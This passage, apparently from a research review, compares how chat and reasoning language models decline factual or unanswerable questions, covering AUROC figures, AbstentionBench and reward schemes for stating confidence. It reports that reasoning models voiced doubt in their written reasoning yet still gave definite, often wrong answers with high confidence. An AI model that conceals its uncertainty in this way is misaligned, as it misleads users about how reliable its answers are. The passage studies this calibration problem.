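| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

The chat models had mostly been right to decline these questions. When the Qwen reasoning models attempted them, only 2–4% of their answers were correct, though their average confidence was about 0.7. Accuracy was 10–18% on the questions that both kinds of model attempted.

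These refusals also affect the AUROC comparison, because the factual scores cover only the questions that a model attempted. Suppose a chat model declines 1,000 questions, of which it would have got 3% right, and attempts another 1,000, getting 17% right with an AUROC of 0.62. These figures are close to those for Qwen 2.5 32B. If each refusal counts as the lowest possible confidence, the model's AUROC over all 2,000 questions is 0.74. The models may therefore have become worse at signalling which facts they know, even though their SimpleQA scores barely changed.

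Reasoning training may not be the only reason the Qwen reasoning models are less willing to decline questions. They started from the base model, not the chat version, so they missed the general training that may have taught the chat version to decline. Zeng and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

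*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from, which avoided the problem of different starting points. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. For example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, and less often even on mathematics and science questions with missing information. Letting them reason longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions, but generally left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

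The team also followed one series of open models through its training stages. Abstention mostly improved during fine-tuning on examples and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers.

These results are weak evidence about whether a model knows which facts it has stored, because most of the questions would be unanswerable for anyone. A model can recognise that a question leaves out a necessary weight without knowing anything about itself. There are also signs that the models noticed more than their answers showed. The reasoning models expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than the chat models did in their answers, yet they still ended with a definite answer. A prompt that described when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often, without retraining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found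 that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain.

Training a model to abstain improves discrimination less than training it to state accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA by giving a model 1 point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. They then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its AUROC was 0.61 on HotpotQA and 0.59 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 for the model rewarded for accurate confidence. With half a point for declining, the model only has to learn whether its chance of being right is above 50%, so it gains nothing by distinguishing a 60% chance from a 95% one.
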